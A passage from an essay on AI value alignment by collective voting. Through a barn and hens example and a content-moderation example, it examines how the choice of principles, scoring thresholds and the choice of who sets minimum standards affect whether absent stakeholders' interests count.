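An interest can also be represented in a vote when its holder does not take part. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theory does not require voters to be people. Philosophers of science have treated simplicity and accuracy as voters that rank rival theories, and ethical principles could similarly rank an AI system's possible outputs.

In their design, people rank several responses and explain their rankings by rating how well each response satisfies the principles on a fixed list. The system learns to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine these ratings into one. In the barn, the system could then rank the options Z, Y, X on the principle "reduce animal suffering" without anyone claiming to represent the hens. One advantage is that the question "Which level of crowding is best for the hens?" is at least partly factual, so a farmer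 who would never vote for Z might still answer it honestly.

But the list of principles can decide the result. Suppose "keep food cheap" ranks the options X, Y, Z, and the system counts by the Borda rule:

| Principles on the list | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap food, less suffering | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Those two and farm profits (X, Y, Z) | 4 | 3 | 2 | X |
| Those two and disease prevention (Z, Y, X) | 2 | 3 | 4 | Z |

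Cheap food and farm profits represent nearly the same interest, so giving each a vote counts that interest almost twice. Designers who add principles until the list looks complete may not notice this.

A more serious problem is how the system learns to combine the ratings. It learns from the overall rankings of the people who took part, and all three participants in the barn example put Z last. The hens' interest is on the list as "reduce animal suffering", but a system that fits those rankings will learn to give that principle almost no weight, or even to count it against an option. To prevent this, designers would have to set a fixed weight for the principle themselves.

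### Who sets the minimum

Researchers often turn to collective voting to avoid difficult moral questions. Baum and Slavkovik argue that voting only moves those questions into decisions about whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, where the moral questions are harder to see.

Their main example shows how early such decisions can matter. A moderation system must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. They count one consideration in favour of removing it, protecting children, and two in favour of keeping it, public access and historical importance. If an option needs two points in its favour to be permissible, only keeping the picture is permissible. If one point against an option is enough to exclude it, both options are excluded.

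They had also noted that the photograph shows a private person who is still alive, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, but the scoring leaves this out. The scoring is a simplified illustration, and they don't recommend ignoring her. Still, a system built this way would have excluded her wishes before any weighing began, and changing the threshold would not have made it count them.

The same argument applies to every protection in this section. Somebody must set the minimum space, appoint the trustee, decide who may appeal and write the list of principles. If the farmer, the retailer and the regulator vote on the minimum space, two of the three have a reason to set it low enough to allow X.

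*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) helps explain why this is so hard for absent parties. If people knew for certain which moral standards were correct, they could justify a rule by showing that it followed from those standards. Since they don't, supporters of democratic methods offer a political justification, that everyone the rule affects had a say in it. The hens had no say, so this justification doesn't apply to them. Another common argument for voting, that people know best what is good for them, doesn't apply either, because the hens are not the ones voting.

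Experts may deserve a larger role when the primary stakeholder is absent. Steingrüber and Baum think neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and describe ways to combine them. Experts could add considerations the public missed, veto some it proposed, or decide certain kinds of case. For example, animal scientists could set the minimum space per hen, and the participants could vote on how much more to require. Experts may also be biased, and scientists who depend on the egg industry for funding may prefer a low minimum.

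Defenders of aggregation have good replies. Conitzer and colleagues treat it as an open question who should take part, how much each person's input should count and whether ordinary democratic standards apply to AI at all, and they do not present voting as a way to escape moral judgement. They also expect wider input to bring public acceptance, which matters for minimum standards too, since a minimum that hardly anybody supports may not survive the next election.

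Experts also disagree, so they need a voting rule too. If three scientists recommend minimums of 600, 900 and 1,500 square centimetres, the average is 1,000 and the median is 900. As with annotators' ratings, the median is harder to manipulate by exaggerating. Social choice theory is therefore still useful for setting the limits on a vote.

Baum and Slavkovik advise making moral assumptions explicit and keeping them open to challenge and revision. A published minimum is more explicit and easier to challenge than a reward model, since anyone can read the number and object to it. Revision is more of a problem, because the people who revise the minimum would profit from lowering it. Lawmakers could allow new evidence about hens to move the minimum in either direction, and require much more than a simple majority to lower it for any other reason.
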